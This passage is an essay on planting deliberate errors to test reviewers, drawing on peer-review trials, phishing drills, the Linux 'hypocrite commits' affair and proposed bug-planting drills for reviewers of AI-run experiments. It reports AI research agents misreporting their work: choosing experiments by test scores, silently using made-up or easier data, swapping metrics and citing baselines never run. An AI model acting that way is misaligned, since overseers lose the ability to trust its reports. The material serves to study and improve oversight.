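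Some of the gain may still have lasted. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review, reports that trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These figures come from a single trial with 418 reviewers and closely match the results for the *BMJ*'s third paper when the two trained groups are combined. Cochrane has little confidence in the result, but a small benefit after six months seems more likely than none.

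Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group recommended it, compared with 76% of the untrained group, and on the third the figures were 91% and 74%. This effect of home study clearly did last. But all three papers deserved rejection, and without some sound papers for comparison, the trial can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgement or merely made them readier to reject.

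A count of errors can also understate a reviewer's skill, because a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw may see no reason to list the other eight. Biased randomisation was the error that reviewers caught most often. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper had found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper, the group that would mainly worry a journal.

### What feedback did the reviewers get?

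The *BMJ* trial used planted errors to test reviewers and a course to teach them. Schroter and colleagues do not report telling reviewers which errors they had missed, so the control group gives a rough idea of what planted errors do without explanation. Its reviewers showed little sign of steady learning. They found an average of about 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.13 in the second and 2.71 in the third.

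Other journals have tried feedback, though not on planted errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, including the one at the *BMJ*. In two comparisons, reviewers received the editor's rating of their review, and in another, newcomers discussed their review with a senior colleague. Overall, these measures did not improve the quality of reviews, although results varied between trials and the estimate was imprecise.

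These trials are evidence against sending reviewers bare scores, but they provide little evidence about feedback on specific errors. A reviewer can learn from an editor's rating that her report was mediocre, but not that she overlooked a faulty comparison on page six. With a planted error, someone can point to the exact line, explain the consequences and ask her why she passed over it.

Experience alone does not seem to be enough to maintain reviewers' skill. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines with time, even though they presumably keep reviewing. A reviewer may read dozens of papers without ever finding out which errors she missed, so ordinary reviewing gives her little chance to learn from her mistakes.

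### Fake emails from the security department

Simulated phishing is probably the largest field test of repeatedly planting the same kind of trap. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations send their staff harmless imitations and give a short lesson to anyone who falls for one. In theory this should train people well, because the test is a surprise, it happens during real work and the feedback is immediate.

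*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested phishing training at UC San Diego Health. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, whom they had randomly divided into groups that saw different material after falling for an email. Slashdot, a technology news site, reported that training improved the failure rate by 1.7% on average. That is a small gain, whether the figure is in percentage points or a relative change.

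The hospital's annual security course did no better. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing scams*, employees who had completed it recently were about as likely to fall for a fake email as anyone else. If the course had taught a skill that faded over the year, these employees should have done better, so it seems to have taught them little that they used.

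One likely reason is that hardly anyone studied the lessons. *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025), a set of slides for a security conference, lists people's failure to spend time on training among its three main findings. An employee who has just clicked on a fake parking notice is in the middle of other work, and she can close the page. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what feedback could achieve if people paid attention to it, though it fairly tests what companies do. The researchers' conclusion, as quoted in HR Reporter's *Cybersecurity training fails to stop phishing*, covers training "as commonly deployed today". A research group could spend half an hour going through a missed bug with the reviewer, but no hospital could do that for thousands of staff.

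Also, only the people who fail get the lesson. Someone who deletes the email because she is busy gets no feedback and may not realise there was a test. A reviewer who happens to approve few experiments in a month could miss the drills in the same way.

The failure rate also depends heavily on the phishing email. Dameff and Mirian's slides stress how well a carefully written one can fool people. If a company's click rate falls from 10% to 5%, its staff may be better trained, or its security department may have sent a less tempting email. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney present three experts' views on why so many of these programmes fail to change behaviour, including the need for meaningful measures of success. For a drill with planted bugs, that means giving different reviewers the same bugs in a different order, so that a month of easier bugs isn't mistaken for progress.

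### One person who speaks up

Phishing exercises may help an organisation more than they help any individual in it. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. Together, the employees quickly detected new phishing campaigns by reporting suspicious emails. Handling the reports took the company little effort, and employees kept sending them throughout the study.

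This can work even when individuals remain easy to fool, because only one person needs to report the email. If 100 people receive the same phishing email and each has only a 5% chance of reporting it promptly, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Once someone reports it, the security team can block the link for everyone, including the people who would have clicked.

An AI-run experiment rarely has 100 readers. If each reviewer finds 29% of the major errors, as the *BMJ*'s did at first, two reviewers would find about half of them and three would find 64%. They would find fewer if they tended to overlook the same errors. Reporting would help more where many experiments share code, because one reviewer who notices a faulty scoring script can protect everyone who uses it. A group with such code should probably make doubts easy to report, whether or not it plants any bugs.

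### How often would reviewers need practice?

Nobody has established how often expert reviewers should practice. Research on learning generally finds that people remember more when they spread practice out than when they cram it into one day, and that unused skills fade. But the Berlin experiments put all their failures in a single session, the *BMJ* trained its reviewers once, and the hospital sent its fake emails to everyone about once a month. None of them compared different intervals. Practice every two or three months would fit the *BMJ* results, but those results are equally consistent with a small gain that lasts much longer.

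Experience of failure has the best support of anything a drill could include, because students who had seen the aid fail did better than students who had only been warned. The failures also need to vary, since people learned to distrust only the function that had failed. In the pilots' experiment at Delft, varied practice also helped with a new but related emergency. The evidence for detailed feedback is more indirect, and consists mainly of the poor results of vague ratings, unread lessons and planted errors that nobody explained.

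A proper test would give two groups of reviewers the same course, and give one group planted bugs with full explanations as well. Six months later, it would test both groups on faulty and sound experiments that neither had seen. If reviewers varied as much as those at the *BMJ* seem to have, detecting a gain of half an error out of nine would take nearly 200 reviewers per group. A laboratory with 20 reviewers, ten per group, could reliably detect only a gain of more than two errors, about twice the best result from the *BMJ*'s training.

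## What harm can planted errors do?

Planted errors do harm when nobody removes them, or when they deceive people who never agreed to be tested. After a test, people may also assume that honest mistakes are further tests. The evidence comes mostly from single incidents, which can show how a test goes wrong but not how often.

### Explosives on a flight to Dublin

On 2 January 2010, Slovak border police hid plastic explosives in a passenger's luggage at Poprad-Tatry airport to test sniffer dogs. The Irish Times' *Slovakian comedy of errors* relays the interior ministry's account that a dog found the explosives and its handler took out one batch, but then had to leave for another job and forgot the second. The passenger flew to Dublin without knowing it was in the luggage.

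Newsday reported instead that the police had used nine bags and that airport security missed the one containing about 90 grams of explosive. The ministry insisted there had been only one bag.

The warnings also went wrong. According to the Slovaks, the police soon realised their mistake and told the pilot, who decided the explosives were safe and took off. The airport then sent a message to Dublin, but it went to the airline's baggage handlers, who said nothing in it suggested an emergency. Three days after the flight, Slovak police phoned the Dublin airport authority. Irish police evacuated the area around the man's flat, found the explosives and arrested him. They released him that afternoon and explained that they could not be sure the call had come from a real Slovak official.

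French police had made a similar mistake in December 2004, when they hid about 150 grams of explosive in a passenger's suitcase at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to HeraldNet's *Missing explosives could be anywhere*, one dog found the bag, but the police lost it while fetching a second dog. They hadn't checked where the bag was going, the Mail & Guardian reported, so it could have been on any of about 100 flights. Four days later it was still missing. The authorities suspended two dog handlers, according to OODA Loop (2004), and the police stopped hiding explosives in passengers' luggage.

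If the official accounts are right, the police failed to get the explosives back in both tests, even though the dogs had passed. The Slovak police relied on one man's memory, when they could have held the bag until someone had counted every batch back out. The French police let go of a bag they could not trace. The Slovaks were still using real luggage five years after the French had stopped. Irish officials and security experts quoted in HeraldNet's *Slovak security test ends with explosives on plane* thought it foolish to use innocent passengers' bags under any circumstances.

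A planted bug could escape in the same way, because finding it doesn't remove it. A reviewer might report that test data has leaked into the training set and get credit for finding the bug, while the faulty file stays where it is. Bugs are also harder to keep track of than explosives, because people copy code. If a colleague copies a faulty script during the drill, correcting the original won't fix her copy.

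### Flawed patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that many other systems depend on. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the maintainers would catch patches that appeared to fix a minor problem but also introduced a deliberate, hard-to-spot bug. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to the code).

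The security conference that accepted their paper later investigated the patches they had sent. Its statement, IEEE S&P (2021), lists five patches from two anonymous Gmail addresses. One was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had used the anonymous address by accident. Another was valid, and the maintainers accepted it. The other three contained bugs and never entered the kernel. The maintainers rejected them, though not necessarily because of the bugs.

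The patches therefore did not damage Linux, but they revealed very little about its reviewers. Even if maintainers normally let through half of all such patches, they would stop all three one time in eight. The conference's programme committee concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims.

Ethics review failed at several points. One of the paper's reviewers briefly mentioned a possible ethical problem, but nobody followed it up. When the researchers posted their abstract on Twitter in November 2020, several people objected. Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues wrote to ask the conference to reconsider, complaining that the malicious patches had not been publicly identified. The conference's chairs then told the researchers to consult their university's ethics board, although the experiment was already over. The board decided that the study was outside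 its remit because it was not research on human subjects. The committee later found that the researchers had given the board too little detail.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, disagreed with the board. The researchers had experimented on him, and he told Times Higher Education, "I was not happy to have this pointed out to me after the fact" (*Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*, 2021).

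In April 2021, the same research group sent more patches. Kroah-Hartman thought they were another test and banned the whole university from contributing to the kernel. More than 80 developers then helped recheck the university's earlier work, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that, of 435 commits, the developers found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, and that later changes had already fixed another 25.

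So about 15% of the commits had been faulty when they entered the kernel. If the university submitted them all in good faith, as it says, these were natural errors that the maintainers had missed. The recheck accidentally produced much better evidence about the limits of kernel review than the planted patches had.

The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper before the committee could vote on retracting it. The Linux Foundation's advisory board said that trust would be hard to restore until the university set up its own review of proposed work. The Linux kernel's *Researcher Guidelines* now state that developers have consented to receive contributions made in good faith, but not deliberately flawed ones. The guidelines warn that such patches drain developers' time and morale and put users at risk.

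### Approved tests can still do harm

The maintainers complained that nobody had asked them, but permission doesn't prevent every kind of harm. In December 2020, the US web company GoDaddy sent hundreds of its employees a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people failed it, according to The Copper Courier. After public criticism, the company apologised for being insensitive during an economic crisis. Its spokesman told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that the test "mimicked real attempts in play today".

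That is probably true, since a criminal would willingly promise a bonus. But the email also hurt people because it was realistic. A research group could make the same mistake by planting an error that makes a colleague's failing project seem to have succeeded. This would test very well whether she questions welcome results, but she might never forgive the person who planted it.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) raises a different problem. In the study, 115 students aged about 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. An AI model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's answer to be materially wrong but still sound fluent. The students couldn't switch this off, and nothing on the screen revealed it. The researchers wanted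 to see how students notice and respond to unreliable answers.

Unlike the Minnesota researchers, they had an ethics board's approval beforehand, written consent from parents and agreement from the students. But all students did the same activities whether or not they had consented, so it seems that refusing kept a child's data out of the study but didn't spare her the false answers. Students were at least taught in the workshops that chatbots make things up, and were asked to look for mistakes.

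The planted answers may also have taught some students a false lesson. One middle-school student said that his chatbot had been making a lot of things up until he added a rule telling it to double-check its information, which "helped a lot". The rule may have made the chatbot more careful, but the software also stopped inserting errors once a student's instructions earned good enough grades, and that may be why he saw an improvement. Unless someone explains this to him, he may trust other chatbots too readily because he has told them to check their answers.

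### Honest mistakes that look like tests

Three planted bugs cast suspicion on hundreds of honest contributions from the University of Minnesota. The patches that a group there sent in April 2021 were poor, but the university says the group sent them in good faith to fix bugs that a new tool had found. On 29 April, Kroah-Hartman still wrote that commits from the university's addresses had been found to be in "bad faith". Machek (2021) replied on the kernel mailing list that the researchers had deceived the maintainers in 2020 but not in 2021, and asked, "Do we owe them apology, too?"

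Anyone who plants errors should be able to tell people promptly whether a suspicious item is theirs. When LIGO's scientists suspected that their first real gravitational wave was a fake, they could check the secret channel that recorded planted signals. The kernel maintainers had no such record of planted patches, and the Irish police could not be sure who had phoned the airport authority.

Reviewers could also make the opposite, possibly worse, mistake. They may assume that a serious natural bug is planted and leave it for the organisers to remove. Airport researchers have a similar worry about screeners who have only ever seen fake bombs. That code reviewers would react this way is only conjecture, but organisers could guard against it with a rule that reviewers treat every bug as real until someone with the record of planted bugs says otherwise.

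### Working for the score

There is fairly direct evidence that frequent planted errors can cause false alarms, which nearly tripled under Chen and Howe's catch-trial scheme with blurred discs. A manager could make this worse by paying reviewers only for the errors they catch.

In the earlier example, Anna caught 80% of faulty experiments and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones, while Ben caught 90% and wrongly flagged 20%. If a bonus for hits persuades Anna to behave like Ben, her score will improve. But if 5 of every 100 experiments are faulty, she will on average catch only 0.5 more faulty experiments per 100 reviewed and raise 9.5 more false alarms, which is 19 extra false alarms for each extra faulty experiment caught.

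Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores. We can only guess how reviewers of experiments would respond to similar incentives, but they would have easy ways to cheat. They could warn each other about the planted bugs, or compare a file with its previous version to find the changed line. A reviewer might compare versions without thinking of it as cheating, since looking for recent edits is a sensible way to find mistakes. But this won't reveal a bug that has been in the file since the AI system first wrote it.

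Even well-meant rewards for spotting planted errors can draw reviewers' attention away from real ones. Houston's forensic laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a planted case. This helps the laboratory make better fakes, but it also gives analysts a small reason to hunt for them. A research group that rewards its reviewers would do better to give at least as much credit for finding a natural bug as for finding a planted one.

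### Does a realistic test have to be secret?

In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers wrote that they hadn't asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been "on the lookout for the hypocrite patches". The worry is reasonable, since people who expect a fault are more likely to report one, and airline pilots recover from a stall better when they know it is coming.

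People can know that tests take place without knowing which item is a test. LIGO's blind injections and Houston's planted cases both worked this way, and Houston's analysts still recognised few of the fakes. The Minnesota researchers could have asked maintainers to agree to receive a few flawed patches at some point over the following year. That would have given maintainers a say in whether they were tested without revealing when the patches would arrive.

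Reviewers who know about the tests may be more careful than usual, which makes the tests somewhat less realistic. This matters a great deal in a single study of how people behave when nobody is testing them, but much less in a permanent programme. If reviewers always know that a bug might be planted, that extra care is part of how they ordinarily work, which is what the organisation wants to measure.

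The conference's committee suggested running a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project instead, which it believed would have produced equal or better science with much less risk. The simulation would have been safer, but volunteers would have known they were in an experiment, so the results would have shown less about how a busy maintainer performs on an ordinary day.

Ethics codes strongly favour consent. Under the Belmont Report (1979), which sets out the basic US principles for research on people, researchers should let people choose what happens to them. Under the Menlo Report (2012), which adapts those principles to research on computer systems, researchers should also weigh probable harms against benefits and consider people who are affected without being subjects of the research. The committee decided that the Linux study had violated the maintainers' autonomy, even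 though its members could not agree on whether maintainers counted as human subjects. It also criticised the researchers for not debriefing the people they had deceived.

In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the researchers who had first complained to the conference wrote that studies can go ahead without consent in very limited cases. Asking for consent would have to undermine research of overriding public interest, and an independent committee would have to supervise the work closely. The kernel's own rules are stricter, and require explicit agreement from each developer and "full disclosure". It is unclear whether warning developers that some unidentified patches will be flawed would satisfy these rules.

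These codes apply to research, so a company that drills its own reviewers may not have to follow them, but it would still be wise to ask for the reviewers' consent. The Minnesota board's ruling that the study needed no ethics review did not calm the maintainers. Another commenter on LWN pointed out that a senior manager normally approves workplace phishing tests and that employees have usually accepted terms allowing them. But an employee may feel unable to refuse such terms, and GoDaddy's staff were upset anyway. Consent will mean more if reviewers can help decide which kinds of error are off limits and who will see their scores, and can opt out without penalty.

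Reviewers can consent to planted errors only for themselves. The man who flew to Dublin had agreed to nothing, and neither has a colleague who unknowingly builds on an experiment that contains a planted bug. Until the bug is removed, the organisers should either keep the results from her or tell her that they may be false.

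## Which bugs should be planted in an AI-run experiment?

The best bugs to plant are copies of honest mistakes that AI systems make when they run experiments. Researchers have documented many of these mistakes since 2025. Each planted bug should change the experiment's conclusion, and a reviewer should be able to find it in the material she receives. Researchers have also planted errors in scientific papers, mostly to test AI reviewers, and much of their method would suit human reviewers too.

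### Mistakes that AI systems make by accident

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. To check whether test data leaked into training, they secretly corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had never seen those labels could score at most about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest a leak. In 40 runs, they found no leak of this kind.

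But test results did influence which experiments the systems chose to report, and a test set is no longer a fair test once someone uses it to choose between models. The researchers took sets of five candidate experiments and swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then picked that candidate 49% of the time, though it had never picked it before the swap.

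Some runs scored above the ceiling, several of them at 100%, because the systems had silently switched to easier data. The AI Scientist v2 used a small sample of the dataset or made up its own data in five of its 20 runs, and its papers did not always disclose this. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes a similar fault in AI agents for Earth science. Early versions presented made-up climate data with high confidence and cited real datasets as the source. The developers now require each tool to report a failure when it can't reach its real data.

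A metric chosen after the results are in can make a weak method look good. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems picked metrics to make their methods look good. But in 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported other metrics, such as training loss, instead of either of the two accuracy measures in its instructions. A reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell whether the system switched before or after it saw the results.

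Comparisons can also be unfair because the older method, the baseline, had less training or tuning than the new one. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI usage for each. One agent's main claim no longer held when it gave a rival method the same training budget. The agent ran that test itself, after an AI reviewer had rejected its draft.

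Finally, AI-written papers contain numbers that the experiment's own files do not support. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined 53 such numbers and found that 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. So a realistic planted error would usually be a real number from the wrong place in those files. Some systems make cruder mistakes. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), 77% of papers by the coding agent Kimi Code did not match its code or results, and some reported baselines that it had never run.

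The mix of mistakes will change as AI systems improve. Luo and colleagues tested systems that used older models such as o3-mini. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their more recent agents had hidden or misrepresented data in the final papers. Instead, the agents drew sweeping conclusions from hand-picked data and small experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers firmly rejected both of the agents' versions.

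A drill that contains only coding bugs would leave out errors of judgement, which are some of the worst flaws in recent AI research. These are harder to plant because experts may disagree about whether, for example, a dataset is too small. But some cases are clear enough to score. One agent tried a handful of signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal existed. An organiser could plant the same error in a sound paper by changing "none of the six signals we tried worked" to "no signal can work".

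### Making and grading the errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as contradictions between sections. Each type came in three levels of severity:

| Severity | Example of a planted error in the numbers |
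|---|---|
| Subtle | A table gives 47,269 galaxies instead of 47,279 |
| Clear | A 200-fold speed-up cuts 13 hours to 6 minutes (it should be 4) |
| Blatant | 40% of cases are impossible and "the remaining 75%" are possible |

Reviewers received four versions of each paper. One was clean, and the other three each contained one error of every type. Each type appeared once at each level of severity across those three versions. Spreading the errors out kept any one version from being implausibly bad.

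A language model wrote the errors, and a program accepted each one only if the text to be replaced appeared exactly once in the source file, the new text was different, the citation labels stayed the same and the paper still compiled. These checks ensure that there is a change and that someone can locate it, but they can't show that the change is a mistake or that a real author might have made it.

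The instructions to the language model can help make planted errors realistic. For *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of planted errors, researchers told the model to undermine one of the paper's key claims, keep the rest of the paper consistent with the change, and imitate a mistake the authors might have made. It also helps if the person planting the errors knows the work well. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues planted 90 errors in five papers that members of their team had co-written.

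The clean version shows how often a reviewer complains about sound work, although some complaints may be about real mistakes by the original authors. Zubeldia and colleagues report that, for most AI reviewers, fewer than 10% of the complaints about clean papers were clearly false. That figure is a share of complaints, but the false alarm rate used to calculate d' is the share of clean papers that a reviewer wrongly criticises. If a reviewer made ten complaints about every clean paper and nine of them were justified, only 10% of the complaints would be false, but the reviewer would have wrongly criticised every paper.

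Detection generally rose with severity, so the levels seem to reflect how hard the errors were for AI reviewers to find. Human reviewers may find different errors hard. Zubeldia and colleagues also acknowledge that the levels can't be compared across error types. A "subtle" citation error may therefore be much harder to find than a "subtle" numerical one.

How obvious an error is is a poor guide to how much harm it does, so organisers should grade the two separately. A glaring typo is harmless, but a data leak that is very hard to spot can reverse a conclusion. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) counts a false claim as major if it involves a wrong number, an invented result or a wrong description of the method, and as minor if the wording is only exaggerated or imprecise.

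People may not agree on these grades. Bianchi and colleagues used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and human experts confirmed 263 of those it flagged. The experts, the checker or both rated 100 of these as substantive, meaning that they might change the results or mislead a reader, but only 62 got that rating from both. Running an experiment with and without the bug and comparing the conclusions is a firmer test than opinion.

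### Why some bugs should be missing steps

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. His first set was so easy that AI models found nearly every error. To make good errors, he had to delete text as well as alter it. In one paper, for example, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure.

The best AI system found 71 of the final 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions.

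Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. A reviewer who reads "total = total − price" can see that the sign is odd. But if a script never removes duplicates, every line may be correct, and she will notice the problem only if she expects that step.

AI systems may make this worse. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that faulty code from a language model tends to look right, because the model produces whatever is most likely to come next. He adds that people who rely on automation tend to overlook what it leaves out, such as a missing test.

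Deletions also have the advantage of leaving no oddly written line that could reveal the bug. But deleting a sentence from a write-up doesn't always create an error. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. This didn't make the research worse, and many honest papers contain no such statement, so it is debatable whether a reviewer who said nothing had missed an error. Deleting a step from the code is easier to score fairly, because the organisers can show that it changes the result.

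Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they resemble the errors in real papers. His results are good evidence that AI reviewers struggle with omissions, but human reviewers may struggle with them less.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

There is little evidence on how well people catch planted errors in an AI system's work. One measured case is *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), which built an AI system to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

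The researchers replaced 34 of the AI scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They later discarded eight of these because the correct score was unclear from the experts' own scores or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. They told participants that the assistant could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

| AI score shown to the experts | Share of judgements in which the expert disagreed |
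|---|---|
| Planted error of 2 points | 29% |
| Planted error of 3 points | 41% |
| Planted error of 4 points | 55% |
| All planted errors | 44% |
| Correct score | 10% |

The last two rows give a d' of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, so the experts wanted fairly strong evidence before they objected. Some objections to "correct" scores may have been reasonable, because the researchers counted an AI score as correct if it was within one point of their reference score.

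The experts rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. But each expert had already scored the video independently, so if the AI system's score was wrong, keeping her own was usually the right thing to do. The low revision rate therefore doesn't show that experts often recognise a bad score without acting on it, which is what Dong and colleagues conclude.

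A reviewer of an AI-run experiment usually has no earlier answer of her own to keep. If she writes "this accuracy looks rather high" and then approves the experiment, she has noticed something but the error remains. A drill should therefore record whether she raised the problem and whether she withheld approval until someone had dealt with it.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, each AI agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and kept the flawed design. The AI reviewer had also listed the fatal problems among many trivial ones. A human reviewer who does this may technically have found the planted bug, but readers of her report could easily overlook it.

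The 44% figure may not hold for code review. Judging a teaching video is partly a matter of taste, and these experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI scores. Whether an experiment contains a bug is a matter of fact, but finding the bug may take much longer than judging a video.

### One bug at three levels of severity

Suppose an AI system tests a new method for sorting customer complaints by topic. The system combines two releases of a dataset, one with 5,000 complaints and one with 10,000, and the larger release includes everything in the smaller one. A sound script puts all the text in the same format, removes the duplicates, then randomly assigns 80% of the remaining 10,000 complaints to training and 20% to testing. The new method sorts 70% of the test complaints correctly. A simple baseline sorts 72% correctly, so the new method is no improvement.

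If a test complaint also appears in the training set, the new method may just remember the answer. Let's assume that it always gets these complaints right, and that the baseline is too simple to memorise anything and stays at 72%. If a share p of the test complaints have a copy in the training set, the new method's score is

70% + 30% × p

It therefore overtakes the baseline once p exceeds about 7%. Here are three ways to plant the bug:

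| Severity | Code | Log | New method's score | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | The script tests the model on the training file | The same file name appears for training and testing | 100% | Read the file names |
| Clear | The line that removes duplicates is missing | 15,000 complaints, with no mention of duplicates | 86% | Look for identical complaints in both sets |
| Subtle | The line that puts the text in one format is missing | 3,500 duplicates removed, 11,500 complaints left | 76% | Look for nearly identical complaints in both sets |

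In the clear version, 5,000 complaints appear twice, so 10,000 of the 15,000 entries belong to a pair. A test complaint from a pair has an 80% chance that its copy is in the training set, so p is two thirds of 80%, or 53%. In the subtle version, 1,500 pairs survive because the copies differ in spacing or capital letters, and p is 21%.

A score of 100% should make any reviewer suspicious, while 86% might be mistaken for a breakthrough. A score of 76% looks ordinary, and it appears from the log that the script removed the duplicates. A search for identical complaints would find none. But a reviewer who knows that the larger release contains all of the smaller one would expect the script to remove 5,000 duplicates, not 3,500. She could also rescore the model on only the test complaints that have no close match in the training set, and its score would fall back to about 70%.

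The subtle version inflates the score least, but it may well do the most harm, because it still reverses the conclusion and is the most likely to get past a reviewer.

### Deciding whether to use a bug

Before using a bug, the organisers should run the experiment with and without it to confirm that the conclusion changes. If only 3% of the test complaints had copies in the training set, the new method would score about 71%, still below the baseline. A reviewer who ignored that bug might have sensibly chosen to spend her time on something else.

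The reviewer also needs enough material to find the bug. Luo and colleagues planted leaks by changing the code so that the training set included the test set, and altered the logs to match. They then had an AI model examine 200 projects, half of them with a leak. When the model was given only the finished paper, it flagged 47% of the projects with a leak and 56% of those without, which is no better than guessing. When it was also given the code and logs, it flagged 83% of the projects with a leak and 22% of those without.

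A bug can be very hard to find and still be fair. A useful test of fairness is to tell a colleague what the bug is and ask her to prove it is there using only the reviewers' files. In a task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), for example, a script supplies an outdated dataset. The evidence is a mismatched hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents). Few people would spot the bug by reading the script, but anyone who compares the hashes can prove that the file is wrong.

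Judging whether a bug looks natural is harder. The organisers could mix planted bugs with real ones from past experiments and ask colleagues to say which are which. If they do much better than chance, the planted bugs are noticeably different from real ones. The logs, charts and write-up should come from running the faulty code, because hand-edited numbers may be inconsistent, and a reviewer could notice the inconsistency without finding the bug.

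The planted bugs should also resemble the errors that reach human reviewers. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had planted in machine-learning papers. If a group already uses an AI checker before human review, it should run the checker on its planted bugs and mainly use those it misses. The bugs should still cover several kinds of mistake, since practice on one kind may not help with another.

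Finally, the organisers must be able to undo the bug completely. They can check that the code is restored by comparing the file's hash with one saved from the original, which will match only if every character is back in place. The faulty run also produces scores, charts and perhaps a trained model, which restoring the code doesn't remove, so it is safer to plant the bug in a separate copy of the whole experiment and delete that copy afterwards.

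## How would a bug-planting drill be run?

In a bug-planting drill, the organisers would plant a bug in a copy of a finished experiment and give it to a reviewer to check without her knowing it was a drill. They would score what she noticed, understood and did, then tell her about the bug and delete the copy. No laboratory or company appears to have published results from repeated drills like this with people who review AI-produced research or code, so the procedure below is a proposed design rather than an established practice.

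Some AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted failures. But *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) says that no comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors "has yet been run or publicly shared". It notes that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. A company could still be running drills privately.

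Researchers have planted errors in one-off experiments. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), for example, people reviewed code with injected faults, some of it labeled as written by an AI tool, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose secretly adding mistakes to the AI advice that doctors and other professionals receive. They outline a trial with about 150 medical students but report no results.

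### The procedure

1. Reviewers agree that some of the experiments they receive over the coming year will contain planted bugs, on terms they have helped to set.
2. An organiser chooses a finished experiment that the reviewer hasn't seen and that two other people have already checked.
3. The organiser copies the code, data and logs to a separate place. The copy can't write to shared folders, and AI agents that read old results to plan new experiments can't see it.
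4. Someone who takes no part in the review plants the bug in the copy and reruns the experiment.
5. The organiser enters the bug in the sealed record, with the changed lines, the evidence that exposes it, the scoring rules and a closing date.
6. The reviewer receives the copy in her usual queue and checks it with her usual tools and deadline.
7. After she submits her review, someone scores it against the sealed record.
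8. The organiser tells her about the bug the same day and goes through it with her.
9. The organiser deletes the copy, searches shared storage for stray files from it and asks the reviewer what she saved or sent on. A second person confirms that nothing is left.

During a drill, the reviewer's approval must not release anything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that letting a test of an approval step change the live system "converts a test into an incident". For drills in which doctors check AI-written emails to patients, Hunter and colleagues suggest setting up the email system so that nothing is sent.

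The second step may be the hardest in a small group, where everyone has heard about everyone else's experiments. The organiser could use work from another team, or copy an experiment as soon as it is finished and send the original to a different reviewer.

### One reviewer's drill

Suppose Ruth reviews experiments and Tom organises the drills. Tom chooses the experiment on sorting customer complaints, and a colleague plants the subtle bug by deleting the line that puts all the text in one format. In the rerun, the new method appears to beat the simple baseline by 76% to 72%.

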